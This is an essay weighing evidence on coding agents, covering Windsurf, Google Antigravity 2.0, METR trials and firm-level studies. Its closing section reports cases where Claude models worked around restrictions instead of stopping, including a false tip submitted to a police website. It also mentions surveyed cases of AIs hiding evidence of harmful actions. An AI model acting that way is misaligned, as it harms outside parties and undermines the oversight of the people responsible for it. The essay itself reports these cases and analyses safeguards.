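Antigravity 2.0, released in 2026, separated the Agent Manager from the IDE. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Antigravity 2.0 takes ‘IDE’ out of its new IDE* quotes Google's explanation that a surprising number of people used the Agent Manager for tasks other than software development, although it was not particularly intuitive for them inside an IDE. The newsletter thought the new design copied the Claude and Codex desktop apps, and that Google looked indecisive about what to do with the IDE. Meir Lador's *100X engineering with AI agents in Google Antigravity 2.0* (2026) describes a massive shift from traditional IDEs to agent-first platforms.

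Google still lists the IDE as one of five Antigravity products, along with the main app, extensions, a command-line tool and a software development kit. The IDE has a much smaller role than in 2024, when Codeium built an entire editor so that its agent could work well. This change is consistent with Codeium's statement at the time that an agent working alone hardly needs an IDE.

Antigravity therefore kept the editor, human review and the option of giving an agent feedback during a task. But the main argument for Windsurf, that developer and AI should work through the same sequence of edits, is no longer central, and Google now emphasises delegation. The description of its 2026 conference session *The future of software development*, with the leads of Gemini and Antigravity, says coding is moving from writing boilerplate to "curating outcomes". When Schneider interviewed Mohan that November,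 Google billed the interview as a conversation about how autonomous agents and Gemini 4 were reshaping everyday software engineering.

Mohan gave a general reason for such changes in April 2026, when he called anything people build around a model a "massively depreciating asset" in Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind's Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026). He said that people who bet the model won't be able to do the job itself are probably wrong. Much of what set Windsurf apart was built around the model in this way, including its search system, its compressed record of developers' actions and its separate model for applying edits.

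He was not talking about flows specifically, but it is fairly safe to infer that he would include them. A year earlier he had told Lenny's Podcast that his company should make its existing product look silly every six to 12 months, and even make the product's form look dumb. *SWE-1* had also described shared awareness as suited to an intermediate period.

Hou went further in the same Kleiner Perkins episode. He said that developers who can't get their agents to debug themselves and create features without hand-holding will be left behind, and that "if you're typing, you will get left behind." Yet flows relied on developers typing, because their edits were Cascade's best evidence of what they wanted. If they stop editing, the agent needs a written task again, as in the arrangement Mohan objected to in 2024. Plans and feedback can partly make up for this, since developers can still change their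 minds when they see the agent's work. But they will notice a wrong idea later than if they were writing the code themselves, and by then the agent may have built a good deal on it.

Mohan's rule about depreciation also applies poorly to some of his own conditions for autonomy. Better models may well learn when to ask for help and which commands are dangerous. But snapshots and access controls, which people also build around a model, limit the damage when the model gets something wrong, so they probably become more valuable as agents take on more work.

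## Does the evidence bear out the case?

Most of the evidence for Mohan's case comes from Codeium or from Mohan himself. Outside researchers have since studied whether AI coding tools help developers, how assistants compare with agents, and how much supervision agents still need. They have learned a fair amount about productivity, but much less about shared context.

### Users, acceptance and share of code

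Over a million developers used Windsurf in its first four months, according to Lenny's Newsletter. Anthropic, whose models did much of Cascade's planning, published an undated case study titled *Windsurf enables collaborative software development agents with Claude*. In it, Jeff Wang of Windsurf said that the product's AI wrote nearly half of all new committed code at companies that installed it. He also reported a 38 per cent improvement in how often developers accepted its suggestions.

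Windsurf was clearly popular, but none of these figures measures how much it helped. The editor was free, so it was easy to try. The company also said that retention was very high, which would be better evidence that it helped, but gave no number. Acceptance figures, including Mohan's claim that acceptance tripled in the new editor, don't show how much of the code developers kept, because they can accept a suggestion and rewrite it ten minutes later.

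The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret. Suppose a feature used to take a developer 100 lines. With AI it takes 200 lines, and the AI writes half of them. The company can report that AI writes 50 per cent of its code, but it has the same feature and twice as much code to maintain.

### An experiment that measured time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measured working time instead. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed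 or disallowed AI for each task.

When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it tested a similar product with similar models at about the time Mohan was giving his Windsurf interviews. It defined the effect of AI as:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for their predicted difficulty, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. The estimate was imprecise because there were so few developers, and its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

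That mistake makes any self-reported productivity figure hard to trust. The trial also shows that the amount of code can be a misleading measure. When developers could use AI, they produced 47 per cent more lines relative to the task's predicted length, even though they took longer to finish.

Becker and colleagues looked for explanations in screen recordings, interviews and usage data. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced. They also said the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project.

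This last complaint supports Mohan's view that a written task leaves out much of what matters, but a record of one afternoon's edits is unlikely to supply what someone has learned about a project over five years.

The trial doesn't show that AI slows developers in general. Becker and colleagues warned that their participants knew the code unusually well and that the projects were large and mature. They thought AI might speed people up a lot on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Codeium's favourite examples, such as the partner portal, were work of that kind.

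### Why the result is now out of date

In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, that covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no change.

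METR considered even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do long tasks by hand.

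Another difficulty, relevant to Antigravity, is that some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken them. An agent might need three hours for a job that takes 20 minutes of a person's attention, and the 20 minutes matter more if the person uses the rest of the time well.

People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap would make sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that takes minutes but isn't very important. METR's staff, who knew about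 the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

By contrast, a survey by Atlassian, which makes software for engineering teams, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). The tools seem unlikely to have become so much worse while the models improved. Developers may have started to count the time they spend correcting AI, or they may now measure savings against a working week that already includes AI. Either way, the survey is another reason to distrust time savings that developers report from memory.

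AI tools probably now save many developers time, but less than the developers think. METR believed that developers gained more from them in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### Assistants compared with agents

None of METR's experiments tested Cascade or separated the effect of shared context from that of the model. The closest comparison is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include code changes, task lists and calendars, and came from Jellyfish, a company that analyses the activity of engineering teams.

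Chen and Stratton compared agents with AI assistants, which include autocomplete and copilots. Firms adopted these tools at different times, often because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. The economists could therefore compare changes at firms that had adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't. This method assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

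Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and projects that teams had marked as complete in their tracking software. The pull requests in the table below are sets of code changes that developers submit for others to review.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more, not statistically significant | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
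| Pull requests | 5% more, not statistically significant | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small increase, not statistically significant | Small increase, not statistically significant |

Agents led to much more code but no clear increase in finished software, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. A real gain could have been hidden if tasks had become larger, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of that when they used machine learning to predict how long each task should take.

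They traced the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and received more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Developpez.com's *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on what appears to be the same study, puts the increase in review times at 49 per cent.

This fits Codeium's complaint about the review work that agents create, but the study doesn't show that flows solve the problem. Its data on AI use came from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and it did not compare agents that follow the developer's edits with agents that only receive instructions. Shared context might prevent some misunderstandings and so reduce revisions. But it would not reduce the amount of code, so an agent that writes 30 per cent more code would still give reviewers more to read.

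A direct test would keep the model and the editor the same and hide the record of recent actions from the agent in a random half of sessions. Researchers could then compare how much developers had to explain, how often they corrected the agent and how long the finished change took, including review. Codeium's test with stripped commits covered only part of this, namely whether a model could guess a developer's intention.

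Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, according to GitHub figures reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). That was over 40 per cent of the platform's total, up from 17 per cent in March. These numbers have the same weakness as Windsurf's share of committed code, and GitHub sells coding agents. Still, developers are evidently willing to hand over a task and look at the result later, which Codeium considered the inferior arrangement.

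### How far agents get without help

Part of the reason is that agents can now do much longer tasks. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, when Cascade was four months old, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

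The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the human times were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

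Even an accurate horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a developer can leave an agent alone for three working days, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length and somebody has to notice when it does. The tasks used to measure the horizon also have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. For example, an automated test can confirm that a checkout page takes payments, but not that the next person who has to change the code will understand it.

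Agents are weaker still where the work is mostly judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

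Figures from inside AI companies also show people doing much of the work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. At Google, AI wrote most of the production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

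Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and this kind of work. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the task lengths he estimated from METR's trend were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. He derived the benchmark estimates indirectly, from a general index of model capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But even a gap a third as large would matter to anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised.

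Google's figures fit Mohan's expectation that developers would stay involved even when AI wrote most of the code. But the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how much they do, since a developer who redesigns a change and one who tells the agent to rename a variable may both count as having steered it.

### Can people review that much code?

Mohan's arrangement also requires people to recognise bad code, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. In METR's 2025 trial, pull requests were of similar quality whether or not developers had used AI. The developers were experts working on their own projects, which had strict standards, and they rejected or repaired much of what the AI wrote. The trial shows that careful review can work, but that it takes a lot of time.

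Few companies can have every change reviewed by someone with five years' experience with the code. InfoQ reported that engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

The extra comments and revisions that Chen and Stratton found are also ambiguous. They may mean that agents write worse code, or that reviewers trust agents' code less and check it more closely. In both cases reviewers are catching problems, but the number of comments doesn't show how many they miss. An experiment could measure this by planting known errors in agent-written changes and counting how many the reviewers find. Neither METR's trials nor Chen and Stratton's study did this.

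### Working around restrictions

Review comes too late for actions that take effect immediately, such as the destructive commands that worried Mohan. Recent incidents at Anthropic involved other people's systems.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and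 reporting the tip "unacceptable".

These incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so they don't show how often a coding agent does something similar for an ordinary customer. METR's survey also collected cases in which AIs had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence, but METR has not yet analysed them.

Anthropic's report gives some evidence about which of Mohan's safeguards are likely to work. Restoring a snapshot could not have withdrawn the tip to the police. Letting a language model decide which commands need approval, as Hou described for Windsurf, helps only if the agent stops when it is refused. Cutting off internet access, as Anthropic did, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it also prevents any work that needs the internet, including some of the browser testing that Google advertises for Antigravity.
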